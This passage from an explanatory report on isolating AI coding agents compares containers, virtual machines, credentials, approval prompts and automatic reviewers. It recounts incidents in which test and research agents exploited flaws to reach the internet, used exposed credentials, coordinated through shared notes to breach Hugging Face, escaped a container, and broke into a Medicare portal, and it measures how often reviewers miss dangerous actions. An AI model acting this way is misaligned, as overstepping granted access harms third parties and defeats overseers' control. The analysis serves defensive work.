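Irregular says the later disclosures all concern the same issue that its first customer disclosed on 30 July, so these announcements don't describe four independent failures. It also says the issue came from a single test scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of three different scenarios. One faulty network setting behind several scenarios would explain the discrepancy, but neither company reports one.

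Irregular disabled the test whose fictional name matched a real domain and reviewed its logs. It had checked the name when it designed the test but missed the domain, which wasn't widely known. It now argues for repeating such checks before every run, because people constantly register new domains. OpenAI said it would review how it approves internet access, isolation, credential handling and stopping conditions in outside tests.

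Irregular also argues that some tests need an internet connection because real attackers use one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately allowed internet access in a test that began on 25 July. In the prompt, AISI listed the simulated networks the agents could attack and several off-limits systems, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test's scope. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. In one of the two, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token that the other company's agent had left publicly accessible.

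AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The internet connection was intentional, but agents still acted outside their permitted limits. AISI was monitoring outgoing traffic and caught them in three days, while Anthropic's earliest incidents went unnoticed for roughly three months.

### OpenAI's notices to outside organisations

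The agents in these tests were instructed to attack something, but OpenAI's review of past training and testing also found trouble in agents doing ordinary research. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) added an early update to its statement on the Hugging Face breach, describing a small number of cases in which models had used publicly exposed credentials to enter accounts on other services. The company had notified dozens of third parties by 25 September, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). On 30 September, OpenAI put the number at more than 100 organisations, counting notices sent up to 26 September.

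Infobae's *OpenAI notificó a más de 100 organizaciones sobre la actividad maliciosa* (2026) explains that OpenAI sends a notice when a model gets round security controls without authorisation or makes a service less available, and also when OpenAI is unsure whether some data was meant to be public. A notice therefore doesn't mean that an agent saw private information or compromised a system, so the total of more than 100 notified organisations isn't a count of break-ins. That total could rise, because OpenAI was still working through about 50 petabytes of records, at a cost of more than half a million dollars a day.

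OpenAI sorts the activity into five categories: bypassing access controls, using exposed credentials, injecting queries or commands, reaching the internals of running software, and "agent spam", which means posting material on other people's websites that the owners may then have to clean up. One target was a schoolteacher's chemistry wiki, which agents edited nearly 30 times from May to July, adding links that other agents could use in their own tasks (Fortune, 2026). Agents also used other people's exposed API keys to get round limits on automated access to public FBI crime figures. Researchers who traced the activity stress that this wasn't a hack of a private FBI database. Still, the leaked keys had become ambient credentials, available to any agent that could search the web.

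Data leaked over the same connections. OpenAI said agents in its research environment had sent training and evaluation data to outside services, and Newsroom America reports that the company was removing user images from hosting sites.

OpenAI said that some models "did not have the ideal restrictions applied", in a statement reported by Reuters and reprinted in Business Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026). OpenAI had given some agents internet access on purpose and restricted it too loosely, whereas the companies in the Irregular cases intended no connection at all.

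California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports that the suit claims the company lost control of its agents at least 80 times in internal tests and made only 27 of the cases public. The headline uses the word "admitió" (admitted), but the article attributes both numbers to the lawsuit. OpenAI's figure of more than 100 doesn't contradict the 80 alleged incidents, because it counts notified organisations.

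Bonta argues that users, outside platforms and other organizations connected to the internet shouldn't bear the cost of containing such attacks. OpenAI rejects the claim that it systematically neglected safety. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI replied that it had investigated the Hugging Face breach in detail and strengthened its monitoring, and that every major developer faces these risks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has also agreed to give four outside evaluators access to its internal models and systems.

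### The Medicare statistics portal

In the best-documented case from OpenAI's review, OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. According to Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, the portal blocked access to some information, and the agent chose to "scale the fence".

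Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November.

| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email, almost 36 hours later |
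| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach |

Earlier reports date the access to 18 June, probably because it was still the 18th in the United States.

OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. It found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or credentials, or deleted anything. The portal holds aggregated figures for researchers, and Marles called the impact "relatively minor". Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* also quotes him as saying that the agents' contact with the websites of three other Australian bodies appeared normal. On 28 September, however, OpenAI included those websites among the government sites its models had accessed in unauthorised ways.

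OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach caused more anger than the loss of data. The company took up to 54 days to record the incident and at least another 29 to report it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the late notice but said the inquiry would also examine why government systems hadn't detected the breach. The news took nine days to reach his office after OpenAI's email arrived. The government has since set up a taskforce, and the minister responsible has asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer, better-protected platform.

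The agent was doing an ordinary task, looking up public spending. Nobody had planted an instruction, and the agent needed no password, so narrower credentials wouldn't have prevented the breach. An allowlist that excluded the portal would have, but a research agent is useful largely because it can visit sites nobody listed in advance.

### The Accenture allegation

TechRadar's *It’s 100 percent a national security threat* relays Wired's reporting that a contractor from the consulting firm Accenture allegedly used a personal Claude account to run Claude Code on the US Defense Department's internal network for unclassified information. The contractor allegedly gave the agent login credentials so that it could write and deploy code. The agent also needed internet access to work. Wired's sources say that it had this access for two months and sent the credentials and a map of the network to a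 third-party website.

Accenture says that the allegations "were thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit". The department declined to discuss its networks. TechRadar describes the credential leak as confirmed but doesn't name anyone who confirmed it. The public has only the claims of unnamed sources and a denial that Accenture has a strong interest in making.

Even if the account is accurate, the cause is unclear. TechRadar doesn't identify the website or say why the agent contacted it, so this could have been overreach, prompt injection or something the contractor requested. If the agent did run on that network under a personal account, it would have exposed data regardless of the website, because whatever it read on the network would have gone to Anthropic in the normal course of its work.

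### Configuration errors and agent capability

The 2026 test incidents can be read as ordinary configuration mistakes. ITPro's opinion piece *The OpenAI and Anthropic containment breaches are a bit spooky* argues that the agents were software doing what their operators had directed, and that businesses should check their settings regularly. The Irregular cases fit this reading well. Closing the internet connection would have prevented all of them, and the models mostly used basic techniques such as trying weak passwords. Irregular said there had been no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Anthropic likewise considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. Both companies have reason to prefer that description, but the details they published support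 it.

The other reading is that capable agents make the same mistakes more damaging, because a connection accidentally left open does little harm until a program looks for a way to use it. OpenAI blames the combination of the testing configurations and the models' advancing capabilities. An ordinary test program that couldn't reach its target would report an error and stop, but Anthropic's research model scanned thousands of other machines. Mythos 5 needed an account to publish its package, and it kept trying to get one after several attempts failed.

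The two readings explain different parts of the same loss, which can be written as a product:

expected damage = P(open path) × P(agent misuses it, given an open path) × average damage when it does

Configuration errors account for the first term, but the other two depend on the agent and can grow even if people make no more mistakes than before. The second reading therefore seems better, because it includes the first. The evidence that newer models raise the total is weaker. Nobody has published a comparison of several models under the same faulty setting, and the newest of Anthropic's three models was the one that stopped. Irregular says that most leading models could easily have broken into the website with the matching name, so the skill required was already common.

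The incidents are also weak evidence of how often this would happen with a coding agent like Ruth's. The test agents were told to break into something and ran without some of the usual safeguards, which Anthropic says would have blocked the behaviour in its released models. The Medicare agent had a harmless task, but it too lacked the safeguards of a public product. However, Ruth's container allows connections to any address, so her agent can reach strangers' systems without a configuration error, and the first term in the product is already 1.

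If she adds an allowlist, she can test it before the agent starts by running a short script that tries to reach a forbidden address from inside the container. Anthropic and Irregular both assumed that a barrier existed, and they gave the model a prompt based on that assumption. Anthropic now says that measures such as checking every path to the internet in advance and watching the logs in real time could have prevented its incidents.

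## What a container protects and what it leaves exposed

An allowlist would limit where Ruth's agent can connect. The container is fairly good at limiting which parts of her laptop the agent can reach. But most of the actions her credentials permit happen on other companies' computers, where the container has no effect.

### How a container works

The processes in a container are ordinary programs running on the host machine. To open a file or a network connection, a process makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. Docker, the best-known program for running containers, configures the kernel to treat these requests differently when they come from inside a container.

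Most of the separation comes from namespaces. A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of something the kernel manages, such as the list of running programs, the file system or the network. If Ruth's agent lists the running programs, it sees the harness and its shell but not her browser. If it searches for her photos, it finds only the container's own files and whatever she has shared. Docker notes that containers on one machine can still contact each other over a network unless someone restricts this. If Ruth ran a local database in another container, her agent might be able to connect to it.

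Control groups limit how much memory, processor time and disk activity a container can use. They stop a runaway test from freezing the laptop, but they don't restrict what the agent can read or delete.

Docker also restricts what root, the Linux administrator account, can do inside a container. Root can normally do almost anything, but Linux divides that power into separate permissions, called capabilities, and Docker withholds those that containers don't usually need. For example, an agent running as root in a default container can't load new code into the kernel.

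Finally, a filter blocks some system calls. Docker says its default filter disables around 44 out of more than 300 and calls this "moderately protective". More than 250 calls remain available because ordinary programs need them. Each one runs code in the kernel that the container shares with the host, so a flaw in that code can let a process in the container reach the host.

Docker warns that a primary risk of containers is that the default settings "may provide incomplete isolation", either on their own or in combination with a kernel flaw. On the same page, Docker concludes that containers are "quite secure" by default, especially if the programs inside don't run as root. Both can be true because the namespace code has run on a large number of production systems since 2008, so an agent is unlikely to get through it by accident, but people still find new flaws in the Linux kernel.

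### How a virtual machine differs

Containers and virtual machines can look alike to users, but O'Reilly's *Container Isolation* warns against confusing them. According to Educative's *Linux Security Technologies*, namespaces divide things the operating system manages, such as files and processes, while a hypervisor divides physical resources, such as processors and disks.

If the agent runs in a virtual machine, its system calls go to that machine's own kernel. An agent that exploited a flaw in that kernel would control the virtual machine but not the laptop. To reach the laptop, it would also need a flaw in the hypervisor or something the laptop shares with the virtual machine.

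A virtual machine's separate operating system uses memory and takes time to start. In *Why sandboxing coding agents is harder than you think*, Alderson still recommends throwaway virtual machines, particularly for agents that need to use Docker themselves. He starts each one from a saved snapshot, which takes seconds on a fast computer and in his experience isn't obviously slower than starting a container.

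Docker's containers need a Linux kernel, so on a Mac they run inside a Linux virtual machine, even if the developer never chose to use one. If Ruth's laptop is a Mac, her container shares the virtual machine's kernel, not the laptop's. But according to LASP's *Advanced Docker Topics*, a guide from a space research laboratory, most programs that set up this virtual machine share the user's entire home directory with it by default. An agent that escaped its container might then find Ruth's personal files without getting past the hypervisor.

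Containers and virtual machines both make it easy to clean up after a task. Suppose Ruth's agent installs an infected library, which changes some system settings and leaves a program running. Deleting the container removes the program and the altered settings. It doesn't remove anything the library wrote to the shared project folder or undo what it did elsewhere. If the library copied her cloud key to a stranger's server, the copy will still be there after she deletes the container.

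### Five harms on the example laptop

The table compares four ways Ruth could run her agent. The default container is her current setup. The virtual machine has the same shared folder, keys and open connection. In the container without credentials, she has also removed the staging password from the settings file. In the container without a network, the harness runs outside it.

| Harm | Default container | Container without network | Container without credentials | Virtual machine |
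|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file on the laptop that Ruth didn't share | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Deleting a file in the shared project folder | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Deleting the production database with the cloud key | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Not stopped |
| Sending the staging password to a stranger | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Not stopped |
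| Attacking the kernel that the container shares | Partly stopped | Partly stopped | Partly stopped | Mostly stopped |

"Stopped" assumes the agent doesn't escape. In the last row, the filter and the withheld capabilities leave the agent less of the kernel to attack, but a flaw in the remaining part could still let it escape. The virtual machine gets a better mark because an attack on its kernel doesn't by itself affect the laptop.

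Moving the agent from a default container to a virtual machine changes only the last row. This improves security for someone who runs hostile code, but leaves Ruth's database and password as exposed as before. Removing the agent's credentials or its network access protects both, even if she keeps the default container.

The two entries for the staging password slightly overstate the protection. In the container without credentials, the agent could still send a stranger the company's private code, which may be as sensitive as the password. In the container without a network, the agent could write a secret into a project file, and Ruth might upload it when she next publishes her work.

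The shared folder can also expose the laptop to harm because a project contains programs, such as tests and build scripts. If an agent changes one of these inside the container and Ruth later runs it outside, it runs with her permissions, even though the container worked properly.

### Authority outside the container

A container limits what the agent can do to the host, but the agent's credentials still work on any system that accepts them. A request made with Ruth's cloud key has the same effect whether it comes from a container, her desktop or a perfectly isolated virtual machine.

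An agent can therefore do serious damage without escaping its container. The agent at PocketOS deleted a volume on Railway's computers using a token that permitted the deletion. A container on the developer's machine could have prevented this only if the token had been somewhere the agent couldn't read.

A container removes none of the 1,198 excess permissions calculated earlier for a classic GitHub token, because they all apply at GitHub. It removes only permissions over the laptop, and some of those remain if Ruth shares a folder with it.

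A remote system can also undo a restriction that works locally. Alderson imagines a developer who locks down a container's network so that the agent can reach only a staging database. Developers often give the staging account far more power than it needs because the data isn't real. On a Postgres server, an account with full administrative rights can run programs on the server, which may have its own internet connection that the container's network rules don't cover. Ruth's staging password gives full control of the database, so she would have to check what else it permits before relying on an allowlist.

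### Settings that weaken the isolation

A container's protection depends on its settings, and some common ones remove much of it. Developers usually choose these settings to get a tool working.

| Setting | Usual reason | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged mode | A program needs powers that Docker normally withholds | The host, because most of the restrictions are gone |
| Access to Docker's control socket | The agent's tests start containers of their own | Docker itself, which can open any of the host's files to a new container |
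| Running as root without user remapping | It is often the default | The whole host, if the agent ever gets out |
| A large shared folder that the agent can write to | The project needs files from several places | Everything in the folder |

Dash0, which sells monitoring software, writes that privileged mode removes nearly all of a container's isolation because it turns off the system-call filter and the limits on capabilities and devices. Access to Docker's control socket is a less obvious risk. Programs use the socket to send Docker commands, and Docker normally runs with root's powers on the host. Docker's own advice is that only trusted users should control it. Alderson recommends a virtual machine for agents that need this access, because the agent can then control a separate copy of Docker.

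With user remapping, root inside the container is treated as an ordinary user outside it. Docker has offered this feature for years but leaves it off by default. Dash0 suggests that running the container's programs as an ordinary user gives most of the benefit with fewer compatibility problems.

A folder shared with a container is writable unless the developer chooses Docker's read-only option. Docker warns that a process in the container can change or delete host files through a writable folder, including important system files. Ruth could make her reference material read-only, but the agent needs write access to the project itself if she wants it to fix her code there.

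### A commit that removed 876 files

A Claude Code user called spikelab ran the agent in a Docker container, with a repository shared from the host. One morning the user's editor showed every file in the workspace as new to Git, because a commit made at 03:33 had removed 876 files, or 181,122 lines, from the project's current version. The session that made the commit had been about an audio transcription tool, and nobody in it had mentioned deleting anything.

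Git prepares each commit using an index, a file that lists what the next version of the project will contain. Ten agent sessions were working in the repository at the time, all using the same index. The user had written one script that added a file to the index whenever the agent edited it, and another that made a commit when a session ended.

Shortly before the commit, the index seems to have gone missing while one session was replacing it. Another session then created a new index that listed only the file it had just edited. When the script made its commit, Git treated every file missing from the list as deleted. (The post gives the total as 876 deletions in one place and as 875 deletions and one change in another.)

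A language model wrote the commit message from the list of changes and described the commit as a removal of "archived logs and obsolete project files". This made an accident look like routine cleanup, and the user says they wouldn't have noticed it in the project's history.

The damage was easy to repair because the files were still on the disk and Git had the earlier versions. The user restored everything from the previous commit. Erasing files from the disk would have been worse, because Git can't restore a file that nobody committed, such as a typical `.env`.

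The container made no difference, because the sessions needed to write to the repository and the user had shared it for that purpose. A virtual machine with the same shared folder would have allowed the same commit. No agent escaped, misused a credential or followed a planted instruction. It isn't clear that any agent made a mistake, since the automatic scripts caused most of the harm.

The user's main fix was to give each session its own Git worktree, a working copy with a separate index. They also added a check that blocks an automatic commit if it would delete more than 10 files and has more deletions than additions. Both measures seem sensible, but the diagnosis is slightly uncertain because Claude reconstructed it from its own session records and the post doesn't identify which sessions collided.

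### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The agents in OpenAI's July 2026 incident started with far less access than Ruth's. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a capture-the-flag test in which each agent had to exploit a flaw in a target program. According to OpenAI's technical report, each run had its own container with no direct internet connection. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) adds that the agents were also meant to be isolated from each other. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated the incident with another, Redwood Research.

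OpenAI had closed the agents' direct route to the internet, unlike the companies whose test environments were connected to it by mistake. But the agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to one service, its own copy of Artifactory, which stores software packages and fetches new ones from the internet. The agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and used it to reach the internet.

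The agents also used Artifactory to communicate, leaving notes in it that other agents could read. METR says they could do this with only the permissions they needed to install packages. All the agents connected to the same copy of Artifactory, which didn't keep their activity separate. The containers kept the agents' files and processes apart, but this shared service connected them, much as the shared index connected spikelab's ten sessions.

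Once online, the agents looked for material about the test and guessed that Hugging Face might host it. One agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that their owners had left exposed in a public dataset, checked that they worked, and shared them with the others. From 11 to 13 July, agents used exposed credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to get into its internal systems.

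OpenAI reported that agents also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and hold material for the attack on Hugging Face, and another to store data. They only read from the remaining two, which played no part in the attack.

### The scale of the attack

METR counted over 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 1,200 agents that used the main message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most did not take part.

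At Hugging Face, agents ran their own commands on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for cloud services, the company's private network and its staff messaging system. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions a log of more than 17,000 events. The company found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets it hosts.

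The effect on customers was small compared with the access the agents had gained. They opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related test, according to an account quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The narrow choice of data fits that description, but Hugging Face still had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace its credentials.

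The agents did not improve their test scores. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of them already had the flag for their task because they had worked out from public code how the test generates it. They thought the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they kept looking for ways to pass a check that OpenAI's version didn't contain.

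### Eight weeks of warning signs

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected an agent scanning the research network | Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and advised that the test needn't stop |
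| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone had gained administrator control of Artifactory | They rebuilt it and replaced credentials, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual use of Artifactory's credentials | Staff began stopping the tests and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

By 8 July, one day after the tests resumed, agents were back on the internet. The first sighting came 54 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests, and the attack on Hugging Face had ended six days before that alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed some of the signs and failed to act on others.

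Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, the two companies worked out that OpenAI's agents were responsible, after OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials.

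As in Irregular's tests, staff expected some suspicious activity. That expectation explains the decision on 27 June better than the one on 5 July, when they had evidence that somebody had taken over a shared service. OpenAI now says that its current monitoring, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is hard to judge because OpenAI developed that system knowing what had happened.

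### What the containers did in the incident

The containers were a fairly small part of the failure. Agents could send messages and make internet requests through Artifactory without leaving their containers. On 9 July one agent took control of the virtual machine that held its container, but OpenAI's network controls blocked its attempt to reach the internet. It got online only through Artifactory.

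On 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face was over, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and take control of the machine running it. Docker warns about this risk, which arises because containers share the host's kernel. Agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters that day.

OpenAI responded by requiring all work in that environment to run in small virtual machines, which addresses the risk of sharing a kernel. This alone wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because an agent in a virtual machine could have reached Artifactory just as easily. OpenAI also initially blocked all outgoing connections and removed Artifactory from the environment, which closed the route the agents had used.

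### How far the incident applies to ordinary use

The test differed from normal coding work. OpenAI had told the models to attack software, and it ran them with reduced refusals and without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and never planned to release. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

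Many of the tasks were also probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A coding agent can get stuck too, but it can usually report the problem and stop.

OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and harness from its public products. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI benefits from that result, and nobody outside the company seems to have checked it. METR and Redwood's investigation didn't cover the effectiveness of safeguards or the full extent of the security breach. Their three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than any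 estimate of how a normal product would behave.

Some of the earlier behaviour came from much more ordinary tasks. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using documents it couldn't download, and it tried and failed to break into Artifactory to get internet access. Five days later, another agent in training needed a missing file of protein data. It had permission to use the internet, and it tried to get the file with an exposed Hugging Face token. OpenAI hadn't asked either agent to attack anything, though both models lacked the safeguards of a finished product.

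The incident helps show what a container can't do once an agent has a network connection and a working credential. OpenAI's agents had to find unknown flaws and search the internet to get both, but Ruth's agent starts with them. The incident is poor evidence, though, that Ruth's agent would break out of its container while fixing a test.

### The case for using a container anyway

Containers still help, because plenty of accidents involve only local files. Alderson describes an agent that runs short of disk space while fixing a bug and wrongly decides to clear the developer's home directory. Even if the developer has allowed it to run only a few commands, such as the project's tests, the agent writes some of those tests, and a test can delete files. A list of permitted commands therefore wouldn't prevent the loss, but a container would, because the home directory isn't inside it.

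A container keeps Ruth's unshared files out of reach of an infected library, and of the agent itself, whether the agent is overeager, mistaken or following a planted instruction. In a container, the Nx malware would have found the keys that the developer had passed in but not the others on the laptop, unless those were in a shared folder. In Ruth's container it would still find the GitHub token and the cloud key, so the benefit depends heavily on what she puts inside.

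Containers also take little effort to use. Ruth has already set hers up, it starts quickly, and it works without her approving anything. She could make it safer without switching to a virtual machine by giving the agent a separate copy of the project and reviewing its changes before copying them back. A mistaken deletion would then affect only the copy. The extra step takes time, and she would have to leave the settings file out of the copy or remove the secrets from that file. She could also start the container without the cloud key, which her agent doesn't need for this task.

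## Written rules, approval prompts and automatic review

Starting the container without the cloud key would remove some of the agent's authority. Many developers instead give the agent broad access and try to control how it uses it. They can write rules for the model, approve its actions one at a time, or have a second model review them.

| Control | Who enforces it | What happens when it fails |
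|---|---|---|
| Written rule, such as "never touch production" | The agent's own model | The agent acts, and nothing else applies the rule |
| Approval prompt | The developer | The developer approves a harmful action, and the harness runs it |
| Automatic review | A second model | A harmful action runs, or the agent loses time because the reviewer blocked a harmless one |

None of these controls changes what a credential permits.

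### Written rules

Developers usually put standing rules in a project instruction file, such as Claude Code's `CLAUDE.md`. The model reads these rules but may not follow them. The agents at PocketOS and Replit deleted production data despite instructions meant to prevent damage.

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared instruction files with 6,541 commits that agents had made in real projects. The agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they tended to follow a given instruction either consistently or essentially never. Instruction files mostly cover things like build commands, so this is only indirect evidence about security rules.

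Security rules matter most when they get in the way of the task. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2026) contains 97 simulated office scenarios in which the agent can't finish without breaking a rule. For example, a payment might lack a required second signature, and the agent should do the rest of the work and report back. In some runs, the harness prompted the agent to keep going until the job was done, and prompted it again when it stopped early.

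| Where the rule appeared | Runs that broke it | Runs that broke it under pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In 98.3% of the document violations under pressure, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. The 12 models differed widely. Without pressure, six broke the document rules in at least half of their runs, while the other six did so in about 6% or fewer. All 12 were models that anyone can download, so the study didn't cover Claude. A project instruction file probably falls between the two rows, because the agent doesn't have to look for it.

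Written rules still help. A one-sentence rule stopped two of the three models Lim and Neo tested from bypassing a read-only file. But Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* warns that when the harness shortens a long conversation, it may drop the message in which the user set a limit. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, a setting that makes the harness itself refuse matching actions.

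Most written security rules have no equivalent built-in control. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) found 870 security rules in 481 public `CLAUDE.md` files. Claude Code had a built-in control that matched the whole rule for only about 4% to 16% of them, depending on how close the match had to be. These percentages apply only to the rules Yan's search found, which were about two-thirds of the security rules in the files. A deny rule can block a named command, for example, but no built-in control can check a commit for secrets. Both kinds of rule look the same in the file, and a developer who writes one gets no sign of whether anything will enforce it.

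### Approval fatigue

Approval prompts leave the decision to a person. Anthropic reported in its March 2026 post on auto mode that Claude Code users accept 93% of them, and by August it put the figure at 97%. In the March post, it also warned of approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop reading them closely.

A high acceptance rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most requests may deserve approval. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 of them are dangerous. A developer who reads every request and refuses exactly those 30 accepts 97%. A developer who refuses 30 at random also accepts 97%, but catches only about one dangerous request on average.

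In a more direct test, described in its August announcement, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, once in each session, replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is good evidence of fatigue. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer with a live database.

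People did better in a second study by Yan, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Those who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. For another group, a model handled routine actions and referred doubtful ones to the user. It referred all seven overreaching actions, but participants approved them 46% of the time.

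The two studies aren't directly comparable, since buying an unrequested airport lounge pass is less serious than running a dangerous command. Yan's prompts were also few and described each action in plain language. By contrast, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most prompts in real products show only a raw command on one line. Even an attentive developer may not be able to judge such a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

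### Switching prompts off

According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. Developers can then work without being interrupted, and the agent can continue for hours while nobody is watching. Some developers may also be changing how they supervise. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users more often turned on automatic approval but also interrupted the agent more.

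Developers who turn off approval prompts lose the chance to stop an action before it happens. Going by the testers' results, prompts might stop about one dangerous command in seven, and a careful developer would presumably stop more. Interrupting the agent can't fully replace prompts, because the developer has to be watching and the damage may take only seconds. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 80 of them the user had let actions run without approval. These figures don't show how much prompts would have helped, since nobody knows how many sessions ran safely without them.

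Anthropic recommends turning off approval prompts only in isolated containers and virtual machines. Deny rules still apply there, but Ruth's container wouldn't protect the production database while the cloud key was inside it.

### Auto mode's results in March 2026

Auto mode is Anthropic's alternative to asking the user for approval constantly or not at all. A second model reviews actions that could do real damage and blocks those it considers dangerous or unauthorised. Anthropic tested it on three sets of actions before release.

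| Actions tested | Error counted | Rate | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees | Blocking a harmless action | 0.4% | 40 |
| 52 real overeager actions | Missing a dangerous action | 17% | 9 |
| 1,000 synthetic data thefts | Missing a dangerous action | 5.7% | 57 |

The first rate means a developer would see about one mistaken block in every 250 ordinary calls. A mistaken block usually does little harm, because the agent can try another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In an unattended run, nobody is there to ask, so the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working.

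The 17% is much less certain, because it comes from about nine misses. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of true rates that fit such a result:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With 9 misses out of 52, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

The interval accounts only for chance, not for other problems with the sample. The sample contains only actions that somebody noticed, so subtler ones may be missing. Anthropic also used the same 52 actions to tune the reviewer, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

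Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched approval prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully. That seems fair given the 17% miss rate.

### The August default and newer evidence

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that by 12 November, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Runs without an interactive user still started in manual mode.

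Part of the case for the change was the study of 1,053 testers. Auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%, while the testers refused 143. Auto mode allowed only six of those 143. Together, they would have caught 943, or 89.6%, so a tired human adds very little to the automatic reviewer.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because developers chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

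Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the reviewer by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve auto mode, and the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended to a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, where the reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed.

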